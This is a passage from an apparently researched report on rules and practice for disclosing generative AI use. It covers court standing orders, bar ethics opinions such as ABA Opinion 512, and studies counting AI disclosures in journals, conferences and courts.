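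It is also getting harder to define what a ban covers. One version of a similar ban in the Northern District of Ohio exempts information from search engines such as Google and Bing. Another version there applies to AI Overviews, the summaries that search engines generate above their results. A lawyer who looked up a case on Google and relied on the summary could break the second version without meaning to use AI.

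### A free-speech challenge

Judge Nina Wang, of the federal court in Colorado, requires an AI certification in every filing, including those that involved no AI. The District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) requires everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign it. If AI drafted any of the language, even language that someone later edited, each signer must certify that a person reviewed it for accuracy and that every citation refers to a real authority. One of Wang's sample certificates names ChatGPT and includes a statement that the client consented to its use. If a filing lacks the certification, the court may strike it without considering it, but the party can refile it.

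The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to lift the order. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, and intruded on work product, the protection for material that lawyers and parties prepare for a case. He also called it legislating from the bench. Wang denied the request on 17 April 2026, writing that the arguments "are without merit". The passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) gives no further reasoning.

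The blog, which is written mostly by law professors, argues that courts routinely compel statements in briefs, such as word counts and certificates of service, and that a lawyer's freedom of speech in a courtroom is very limited. It adds that an order to express a viewpoint, such as putting the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief, might be different. The argument seems right for a factual statement about how someone prepared a filing. But a one-line ruling by a trial judge on her own order binds no other court. The ruling also leaves open whether a judge could demand the prompts, where the work-product objection is stronger.

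### Courts that decided against disclosure

A magistrate judge in the same Colorado court has declined to issue any order on AI. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Between hype and fear*, argues that knowing a lawyer used AI does not show whether a filing is accurate, complete or well supported. She thinks courts can already deal with invented cases, and worries more about bias, overreliance on AI and subtly slanted framing. She also thinks a certificate could make a filing look more careful than it is, and expects small firms and people without lawyers to struggle most with the growing number of orders. She instead advises lawyers to check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they file.

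Other judges reached the same position after considering or trying disclosure. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its work, but it decided not to adopt the rule, as Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* records. In Chicago, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes issued one of the first disclosure orders in 2023. It required parties to name any generative AI tool they used for research or drafting and explain how they used it. He later withdrew the order. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, in effect since January 2025, lawyers and litigants may use AI and should not have to disclose it in a pleading. The court considered its existing rules sufficient.

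New York adopted a similar policy for all its state courts from 1 June 2026. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), lawyers and parties "should not be required" to disclose AI use when they submit papers. Judges may still make their own rules, but the court system encourages them to adopt a model rule that does not require disclosure. Under that rule, anyone who prepares a paper with AI certifies by signing it that they reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

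The committee behind the policy set out its reasons in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). It said federal judges had issued a confusing set of inconsistent orders, many of them vague, which might discourage people from using helpful tools. It also said an outright ban would be hard to obey because people can use AI without knowing it. The committee saw no reason to require disclosure if the signer has carefully reviewed the paper, but the filings that cause trouble are the ones nobody reviewed. It limited the policy to the moment of filing, so a judge who later suspects a problem can presumably still ask about AI use.

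Florida went furthest. On 28 May 2026, in an order titled *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, its Supreme Court forbade local courts to impose AI disclosure and certification requirements by any means, though they may still warn people about AI's pitfalls. Several of the state's judicial circuits had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. The court called those orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork of rules they had created.

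In their place, the court added one line to Rule 2.515, which lists what people represent to the court when they sign a filing. Signers already represented that they had read the document, that there were good grounds for it and that they were not filing it to cause delay. Since 15 June they have also represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After notice and a hearing, a judge can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

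Signers vouch for the good grounds only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new promise about citations has no such qualification. On that wording, a lawyer who honestly believed a chatbot's fake citation has still made a false representation. The new promise covers legal authorities but not facts, so a quotation that AI invented and attributed to a witness would fall only under the older promise of good grounds.

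Florida's approach loses very little for fabricated cases, because opponents can catch them without any disclosure. Patricia Barksdale, a federal judge in Florida, wants the same words in Rule 11. She sent her proposal to the federal judiciary the day after the state court's decision, and it went before the advisory committee on civil rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*.

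### Canada, New South Wales, and England and Wales

A Federal Court of Canada notice, issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024, requires anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to declare this in the first paragraph. They need not do so if AI only criticised or suggested changes to text that a person had written. The court has promised not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone, which removes one reason for hiding AI use.

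In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has different AI rules for different types of document. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, allows lawyers to use generative AI for written submissions. They must verify in the submissions that each authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and they can't rely on an AI tool alone to check this. The court does not allow generative AI to produce the content of affidavits or witness statements, which must state that it was not used. This makes sense because these documents are supposed to contain the witness's own recollection, and an AI-written paragraph might differ from what the witness remembers even if nobody could prove any of it false.

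England and Wales may end up with a similar division. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure there, opened a consultation on the use of AI in court documents. It proposed no general duty to disclose AI use in documents such as written legal arguments, provided a named professional takes responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence.

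### Arbitration

The fullest definition of disclosure for legal work comes from arbitration, where the parties have a private tribunal decide their dispute and can largely choose the procedure. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* (2024) impose no general duty to disclose AI use and leave the decision to each case. Where disclosure is appropriate, it may include the tool's name, version and relevant settings, with a short description of how the person used it. It may also include the complete prompt, with any template, added context and conversation thread, and the resulting output.

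The guidelines go further than even BJPS does because they include outputs. An opponent who has both the prompt and the reply can see whether an error came from the model or from the person who edited its answer. Such detail is also easier to disclose in arbitration, where proceedings are usually confidential and the prompts need not become public. However, the guidelines are binding only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them.

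### Experts

An expert witness's work is harder to check than a lawyer's because a valuation or medical opinion may rest on calculations and judgments that only another expert can follow. American rules nevertheless address experts' use of AI less extensively than lawyers'.

The best-known American ruling came in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. The state's attorney general submitted a declaration by Professor Jeff Hancock, an expert on misinformation, that contained fake citations. The court accepted that the attorney general's office had not known about them, but said that lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they drafted their declarations with AI and how they verified the result (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses*, 2025). These questions are sensible, but they don't cover the AI's version, settings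 or prompts, and the answers go to the lawyer who hired the expert.

A New York judge went further in *Matter of Weber* in 2024, after an expert had checked damages figures with Microsoft's Copilot and could not remember the prompt. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can examine its reliability. New York's 2026 policy against disclosure does not change this, because it does not cover material that a party offers as evidence. Kang's order in California also treats evidence separately, requiring parties to identify AI-generated evidence to the other side with a declaration that it is authentic.

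Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a retained expert's report to include the facts or data the expert considered. An opponent could argue that these include a model's output, and perhaps the prompt as well. But the rule does not mention AI, and it protects drafts of the report from disclosure to the other side.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert to explain it. The output would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony under Rule 702, including sufficient data and sound methods, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment closed on 16 February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It does not list what parties must disclose, but a party that could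 not name the model version or produce the input would have trouble showing that the method was reliable.

The Civil Justice Council's consultation proposed that English experts identify and explain any AI they used for more than administrative tasks. New South Wales already has a much stricter rule, which requires experts to get the court's permission before preparing any part of a report with generative AI. The application must name the program and version, describe the proposed use and its benefit, and identify the documents the expert plans to give the program. If the court agrees, the report must disclose which parts AI helped to produce. The expert must also keep records of how they used the program and describe that use in an annexure, with details such as the prompts, default values and any variables they set. The other side's expert can object before the report is written if the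 program seems unsuitable, and can later start from the same inputs.

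## What do bar associations require lawyers to disclose?

American bar associations have mostly derived their advice on AI from lawyers' existing duties. Lawyers must be competent, keep clients' information confidential, keep clients informed, be honest with courts, supervise their staff and charge reasonable fees. None of these duties requires a lawyer to disclose every use of AI. Whether a lawyer must tell the client depends on how the lawyer used AI and which duty that use affects.

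Each state has its own rules of professional conduct, mostly modelled on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose their licence. Bar committees explain the rules in ethics opinions. The ABA's opinions can persuade state bars and courts but do not bind them, according to *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, a briefing by the law firm Katten. Some committees have deliberately kept their advice loose. New York City's committee wrote in 2024 that lawyers need "guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions" (NY Daily Record, 2024).

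### Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, in July 2024. Three of the duties it covers (confidentiality, communication and fees) can require a lawyer to disclose information to the client.

The strictest disclosure requirement comes from the duty of confidentiality. Model Rule 1.6 protects all information relating to a client's case, not just secrets. Some AI tools learn from what users enter, so a detail from one client's file could turn up in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering case information into such a tool. The committee saw a risk even in a tool that only one firm uses, because it could give the detail to a colleague on another matter, who might pass it on without knowing where it came from.

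For the consent to count as informed, the lawyer must explain why they want to use the tool and how it would help. They must also explain what kinds of information they would enter, how likely other users are to see it, and how someone might use it against the client. A general clause in the engagement letter, the contract a client signs when hiring a lawyer, is not enough. The client usually signs the letter before anyone knows which documents will matter, so a sentence permitting "the use of AI tools" gives them no specific risk to weigh. Lawyers do not need consent to ask a chatbot for general ideas if they enter nothing about the case.

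If the duty of confidentiality doesn't determine whether a lawyer must disclose AI use, the lawyer looks to Model Rule 1.4, which covers communication with clients. If a client asks how the lawyer did the work or whether AI was used, the lawyer must answer. The lawyer must also disclose AI use if the engagement agreement or the client's guidelines for outside lawyers require it.

In some situations the lawyer must tell the client about AI use without being asked. One is when the tool's output will influence a significant decision. The committee gives the examples of predicting a lawsuit's outcome and choosing a jury, where the client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to the tool. Another is when AI affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee. A third is when the client hired the lawyer for their personal skill and would not expect them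 to hand the work to a tool.

The committee acknowledged that it could not list every situation that requires disclosure. In situations it did not list, lawyers should consider how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the case, and whether knowing about the AI would change the client's confidence in the work. The last test is awkward because the lawyer applies it alone and has an interest in deciding that the client wouldn't mind.

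Under Opinion 512, clients usually receive a statement of AI use, along with an explanation of the risks when confidential information is involved. The discussion needed to obtain a client's consent is the most detailed disclosure in the opinion, but it concerns where the client's information will go. A client could learn a great deal about data retention without learning how often the tool is wrong.

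The opinion requires lawyers to check AI output for accuracy, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not reread them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. A client would learn more about the tool's reliability from the result of that test than from the consent conversation, but the lawyer has no specific duty to report it.

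### How the states differ

The Kentucky Bar Association asks for less disclosure than most. Under its Ethics Opinion E-457 (2024), lawyers need not tell clients about routine use of AI for research unless they outsource the work to a third party, charge the client for the AI or have to comply with a court's disclosure rule. North Carolina's 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1 takes a similar position on ordinary research, but requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before delegating a substantive task to AI, much as they would before outsourcing it to a person without a law licence.

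The New York State Bar Association asks for disclosure in more situations. Its April 2024 task force report advises lawyers to tell clients when they use AI tools in their cases, and the association's summary of the report lists no exception for routine work. In October 2026, the association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has separate provisions on disclosure and consent, AI that records conversations, and fees. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, lawyers should not bill clients for the time AI saved them or the time they spent learning a new tool.

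Florida's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, concentrates on confidentiality and recommends that lawyers get a client's informed consent before using a third-party AI program if that would disclose confidential information. The Florida Bar has since drafted a second opinion, on AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that under the draft, lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. A bar committee is due to vote on the draft in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

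Those two notices disclose only that AI is in use, which would be enough for their purpose. Someone who learns that the "assistant" asking about their accident is a program can stop typing and ask for a person without knowing the program's version or prompt.

### California's guidance, rules and statute

California has gone through the subject more thoroughly than any other state, and its three sets of provisions pull in slightly different directions.

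The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a version from November 2023. The earlier guidance said lawyers "should consider" telling clients that they intend to use AI. Lawyers now "must consider" telling them this, along with how they will use the technology and its benefits and risks. A lawyer who considers disclosure and decides against it has still complied. The guidance adds that disclosure "may be appropriate" where AI materially affects decision-making, which is weaker than the ABA committee's position that lawyers must consult the client in such cases. But lawyers must always make sure that clients understand who is advising them and how the important decisions are being made.

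The guidance also requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that poses material risks to that information. Lawyers must review everything AI produces for a court filing and must not let an AI agent file documents on its own. Fee agreements should state how much AI affects the lawyer's rates.

The State Bar is also revising the binding rules, after the state's Supreme Court asked it in August 2025 to consider moving principles from the guidance into them. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes the first proposals, which added language to six existing rules instead of creating a separate AI rule. The second version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would have lawyers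 evaluate throughout the case what they need to tell the client, based on the novelty of the technology, its risks and benefits, the scope of the work and the client's sophistication.

In *Supplemental Public Comment*, Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer, responded to that version by asking for clearer standards on communication and confidentiality. The request seems fair, since two careful lawyers could weigh those factors and reach opposite conclusions about the same client. The amendments are not final, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them for another round of comments, open until 12 January 2027. Even if the court adopts them, they would only add to the official comments on the rules, and in California those comments guide interpretation but are not themselves a basis for discipline.

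California's Senate Bill 574 has more force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) lists the duties the bill gives lawyers. They must keep confidential information out of generative AI systems, take reasonable steps to verify AI output, and correct errors in any output they use. They also may not file a paper containing citations they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering every citation, including those an associate or a research service supplied.

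Carolino's list includes no duty to tell the client anything, but it does bar arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. So from January, California lawyers will have a statutory duty to check their work, but only a duty under the guidance to consider mentioning AI to the client. That ordering makes sense for citations, but it leaves clients worse off when a lawyer's advice rests on something nobody can look up.

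### Israel

The Israel Bar Association's national ethics committee published an opinion on AI in September 2026 for the country's roughly 100,000 lawyers. As summarised by the Israeli news site ynet, the opinion does not require lawyers to disclose that they used AI or how they used it. Ynet reported that lawyers may use AI as a working tool, but may not delegate legal decisions or independent advice to it, or let it handle confidential information without close human supervision. The committee wrote that a lawyer "may not hide behind" AI output. Much like the core of the Californian statute, these rules concern supervision and responsibility.

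### A settlement offer and a routine motion

The difference between these approaches matters most when a client has a decision to make. Under the Model Rules, the client decides whether to settle. Suppose an injured client has an offer of $150,000. The lawyer gives the medical records to an AI tool, which estimates a 60 per cent chance of winning $300,000 at trial. A trial would cost another $40,000, win or lose. Going to trial is therefore worth $140,000 on average (60 per cent of $300,000, less the costs), so the lawyer advises accepting the offer. If the chance were 70 per cent, trial would be worth $170,000 and the lawyer would advise rejecting it.

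Opinion 512 requires the lawyer to discuss the tool with this client because its output influences a significant decision. If the tool learns from the records, the lawyer also needs informed consent before entering them. North Carolina would probably require consent as well, since valuing a case is a substantive task. In California the lawyer must consider telling the client and probably could not justify deciding against it. A duty to verify protects this client much less than it protects a judge reading a brief, because the lawyer cannot look up the correct probability in a database.

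A flag would let the client ask whether the lawyer agrees with the 60 per cent, and why, but it would not help the client judge the number. For that, the client would need to know which records and past verdicts the tool had used, and whether repeated runs gave similar estimates. The client might then notice that the records stop before their second operation, and another lawyer could check whether the injuries in the verdicts were comparable. If five runs had ranged from 50 to 70 per cent, the client would know that the tool could not estimate the figure reliably. An estimate that the lawyer wrote down before consulting the tool would also help, since it is the best available evidence that the lawyer used independent judgment.

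Suppose the same lawyer uses an AI tool that does not learn from its users to draft a routine motion for more time to exchange documents, then reads every case the motion cites. Opinion 512 does not require the lawyer to tell the client about this unless the client asks, the engagement agreement calls for it, or the fee is affected. Kentucky's position is almost the same. New York's 2024 advice is to tell the client anyway. Some judges would require a notice in the filing itself, so the client could learn about the AI use there.

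The client gains little from a process disclosure here, because reading the cited cases takes less time than reading a session log and gives better evidence. A flag that AI was used is useful mainly for checking the bill. Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information for an AI-drafted pleading. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. A client who knows that AI wrote the motion has reason to question a charge for four hours of drafting.

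### Why clients do not get the prompts

Opinion 512, the California guidance and the opinions from Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina do not require lawyers to share their prompts or the model's replies with clients. The California guidance does mention prompts, but as a way confidential information can leak and as work lawyers may bill for.

The most likely explanation is that these committees started from Model Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. Most clients could not judge a prompt about comparative negligence, just as they could not judge the legal research behind a brief, so the committees made checking the lawyer's responsibility. A prompt may also reveal legal strategy, which raises questions of privilege if the prompt is shared beyond the client. This reasoning works well for the motion but is less convincing for the settlement,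 where the client could have spotted the missing operation without legal training.

Clients may still be able to get the record by asking. Under Opinion 512, lawyers must answer questions about how they did the work, and the engagement agreement can require them to hand over saved prompts. When a lawyer's work for a client ends, the Model Rules also require the lawyer to hand over the papers the client is entitled to. Many states take this to mean nearly the whole file, while others let lawyers keep internal notes and drafts, so whether a saved prompt belongs to the client may depend on the state. A large company with its own legal department can negotiate for the prompts in advance, but someone hiring a lawyer for the first time is unlikely to know to ask for them.

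## How often do people disclose, and what do their statements say?

Most people who use AI in their work don't disclose it, but the rate varies widely between settings. In early 2025, about one in 230 papers in leading journals carried a statement that AI had helped with the writing. At a large computer science conference the following year, nearly two-thirds of submissions had one. The Federal Court of Canada received three or four declarations in 2024.

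### Published papers

The largest count is in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which covers 5,114 journals ranked in the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find, 27 banned AI writing, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

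He and Bu looked for disclosures in the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 by searching for words such as "ChatGPT" and "assist". A language model then read the matching paragraphs and discarded those about AI used in experiments. That left 76 papers, about 0.1 per cent, whose authors reported AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70 per cent of the journals had one, so a policy doesn't seem to have made authors much more likely to disclose, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

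He and Bu estimated how many authors had used AI by applying a statistical method from Liang et al. (2025) to 5.2 million abstracts. The method works because language models overuse certain adjectives. For example, one of these adjectives might appear in 1 of every 1,000 human-written sentences and 11 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a new batch of abstracts, the best fit is a mixture of 80 per cent human text and 20 per cent AI text. The method does this for all the adjectives at once. For the first quarter of 2025, the estimate was roughly 17 per cent, about 40 times the disclosure rate.

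Estimated AI use grew at about the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy. The paper's title presents this as a failure, but 96.8 per cent of the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to write and edit with AI. There is no obvious reason why requiring authors to disclose a permitted use would reduce it, and He and Bu acknowledge that the policies may have a different aim. They also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare a journal's papers before and after.

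### The ratio of 40 to 1

He and Bu's ratio compares an estimated share of text with a count of papers. An estimate of 17 per cent could mean that a sixth of authors had AI write their whole abstract, or that every author used it for an occasional sentence. In the second case, far more authors would have used AI without disclosing it than the ratio suggests. The method also works only on groups of papers, so it cannot identify an individual author who should have disclosed.

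Some of the authors who didn't disclose AI use broke no rule. The method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and journals such as JAMA don't require authors to disclose grammar checks. Formulaic technical prose and the habits of second-language writers can also look like AI text. He and Bu checked their estimate with three other methods. Two agreed with it closely, but they also count words and so share many of its weaknesses. The third used the online detector ZeroGPT on only 30 abstracts from each month, and its correlation with the main estimate was 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

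The count of 76 disclosures may also be too low. He and Bu report statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals want them in a separate declaration just before the references. If the search missed many of those, the true disclosure rate is higher, though it would have to be much higher to close the gap with AI use. According to NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), Richard She ran the detector Pangram on thousands of biomedical articles and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4 per cent of those from 2025. Even with that lower estimate of AI use, He and Bu's disclosure rate implies nearly 30 papers with AI text for each one that disclosed it.

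Detectors that score individual papers can show whether papers written with AI help disclose it. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran the commercial detector Originality.AI on 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195, and only six of those (3.1 per cent) disclosed AI help with the writing. Fifteen articles in the whole set had such a disclosure, so the detector missed nine. Those nine may have contained too little AI text to reach the detector's 10 per cent threshold, or the detector may have failed. Either way, it probably also missed many articles that used AI without disclosing it.

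The detector also produced false positives. It flagged up to 2.2 per cent of articles in some months before ChatGPT became popular, and Wolfrath and colleagues think most of those flags were wrong. By March 2025 it was flagging 11.3 per cent, far more than false positives at the earlier rate could explain.

The choice of detector also matters. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 1,000 articles that Pangram had labeled, half as human and half as AI. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the 500 human articles but only 392 of the 500 AI ones. Either Pangram mislabeled some human articles as AI or GPTZero missed some AI text, and the comparison can't show which.

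### What authors tell editors

Authors disclose more often when a journal asks them directly. In 2023 the JAMA Network journals began requiring authors to answer questions about AI when they submit a manuscript. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers for 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of the journals between September 2023 and May 2025 (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). Authors declared AI use for 2,257 of them (2.7 per cent), and the rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent over the period. It later reached as much as 6 per cent, according to *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions—Reply*. Half of the authors who declared AI use gave language and editing as the reason, 11.8 per cent gave data analysis and statistics, and 8.2 per cent gave drafting.

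At JAMA Network Open, authors declared AI use for 4.1 per cent of submissions, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 0.2 per cent of its published articles. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since Wolfrath's begins before ChatGPT existed, covers only help with writing and relies on a search for the names of particular tools. Still, some authors may have disclosed AI use to the editors but not to readers. The editors may also have rejected a larger share of the papers with declared AI use.

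The BMJ Group began requiring authors to disclose AI use in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to the group's 49 journals between then and November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7 per cent), and 87 per cent of those authors had used it to improve their writing. Only 107 mentioned translation, and 15 mentioned code.

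*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (European Association of Science Editors, 2026) contrasts the BMJ figure with earlier studies that put AI use at between 28 and 76 per cent. This contrast probably exaggerates underdisclosure. A researcher who used ChatGPT for one of five papers would count as a user in a survey about their work in general, but would have something to disclose in only one of the five submissions.

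The American Association for Cancer Research avoided this difficulty by comparing detected and disclosed use in its own submissions. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to its ten journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector wrongly flagged 0.22 per cent of the abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release. In 2024 it flagged 23 per cent of abstracts and 10 per cent of methods sections. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed AI use, although the publisher required them to.

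Even a quarter would be poor compliance with a compulsory rule, though the cancer journals may still have done much better than one in 40. If so, a likely reason is that He and Bu could count only published statements, while the cancer journals could count everything authors told the editors.

### Two computer science conferences

Mohapatra and Pruthi reviewed the AI rules of 65 leading computer science conferences, where researchers publish much of the field's best work. Only 35 had a disclosure policy, and 29 of those borrowed closely from the rules of a scholarly society. The four main societies had changed their rules only slightly since 2023, and none specified which details a disclosure should include.

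Mohapatra and Pruthi then surveyed 109 computer science researchers about 21 research tasks. The respondents rated how necessary it was to disclose AI help with each task, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95, close to the midpoint of the scale. Generating synthetic data scored highest at 4.02. Proposing hypotheses scored 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, writing or editing code 2.96, and finding relevant literature 2.46.

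Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when the author supervised it closely. The survey relied on professional networks and mailing lists, so it may over-represent people who already had opinions about disclosure.

For their audit, Mohapatra and Pruthi used Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and classify the AI statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The model's extraction matched human annotators' on all 100 papers they checked. It found statements in 12,577 of the ICLR papers (64 per cent) and 1,290 of the EMNLP papers (40 per cent).

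Editing appeared in 96.5 per cent of the ICLR statements and 81.4 per cent of the EMNLP statements, code in 16.1 and 23.3 per cent, and synthetic data in only 2.1 and 2.5 per cent. Mohapatra and Pruthi correctly conclude that authors mostly disclose the uses researchers consider least necessary to disclose, but this doesn't show that authors are hiding the more important ones. Many more people probably edit their prose with AI than generate data with it, and the audit couldn't measure how many did either.

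In the survey, 71 per cent of respondents expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23 per cent of ICLR statements and 2 per cent of EMNLP statements did so. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed tasks that AI had *not* done, the detail respondents considered least necessary. Statements were usually short, and 91 per cent of those at EMNLP were one or two sentences long.

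One of the longer statements appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authorship did not explain the repetition. It says that a language model refined the prose but had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that the authors accept full responsibility. It includes everything the survey respondents expected, so anyone scoring disclosures by completeness would rate it highly. Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. Perhaps the authors copied a template, or a chatbot gave them the same text when they asked for a disclosure. Either way, a reader can't tell whether it accurately describes any of the 95 papers.

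Mohapatra and Pruthi propose their own template, in which authors name the important tasks AI did and did not do, then explain how they checked its work, for example by saying that two authors tested the generated code. People could copy this too, but the part about checking would be harder to reuse, because an account of testing code looks odd in a paper that has none.

### Why the conference rates are so much higher

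| Papers counted | Where authors disclosed | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Published in leading journals, first quarter of 2025 (He and Bu) | In the paper | 0.43% |
| Submitted to JAMA Network journals, 2023–25 (Perlis and colleagues) | Answers to required questions | 2.7% |
| Submitted to BMJ Group journals, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Required disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| Accepted at EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | In the paper or a submission checklist | 40% |
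| Submitted to ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Separate section of the paper | 64% |

The submission process probably explains part of the difference. ICLR encouraged authors to put their AI statement in a separate section, where a reviewer could easily notice that it was missing. EMNLP authors could disclose AI use in the checklist they submitted with the paper. At most journals, authors have to remember a rule in the instructions, decide whether it applies and find a place for the statement. But the JAMA journals ask every author directly and still received far fewer disclosures than either conference, so prompting authors can't explain the whole difference.

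Computer scientists also use AI more. Liang et al. estimated that AI had modified up to 22 per cent of the text in computer science papers, compared with up to 9 per cent in mathematics papers and the Nature journals. That is about two and a half times as much, whereas the ICLR disclosure rate is eleven times the BMJ rate. Survey work cited by Mohapatra and Pruthi suggests that researchers in fields such as computer science are also more open about AI. The conference papers are also newer than the BMJ manuscripts, and disclosure has been rising.

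The conferences' high disclosure rates also depend on how many authors reported copy-editing. If ICLR had exempted it, there would have been many fewer statements, but about 10 per cent of all submissions would still have had one that mentions code. Nobody seems to have directly compared a separate disclosure section with the usual instructions. A journal could do so by randomly assigning authors to one or the other.

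### Courts

According to the Federal Court of Canada's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), the declaration it requires may cover a whole document or only specific paragraphs. The court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’* that "only three or four" declared AI use, which is at most about one in 7,000.

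Schmitz (2024) reported in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* that the court had received only two declarations when it posted videos in English and French in November 2024 to explain the rule. Justice Alan Diner suggested that people ask whether AI was doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a colleague or student. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after checking that every case is real. AI translation requires a declaration too, but a grammar checker doesn't.

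The videos seem to have made little difference. A year later, Crampton said that very few lawyers had made declarations, although more than half the room would raise their hands when asked at a conference who was using AI (Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). People at a legal conference aren't a fair sample of those who file in the Federal Court, and many may use AI for work that the rule doesn't cover. Even with generous allowances for both, the court should have received hundreds of declarations.

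Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for American courts, where the rules differ from judge to judge. The Decoder does describe a study of AI use, in which researchers ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1.0 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18.0 per cent in early 2026. Many of these filers had no duty to disclose AI use. The rule in the Northern District of Texas, for example, doesn't apply to complaints.

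Compulsory disclosure is rare in Canada too. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that only 19 of the 249 require it. By early July 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged fictitious citations in 186 decisions, up from 111 reported in March.

### Why people don't disclose

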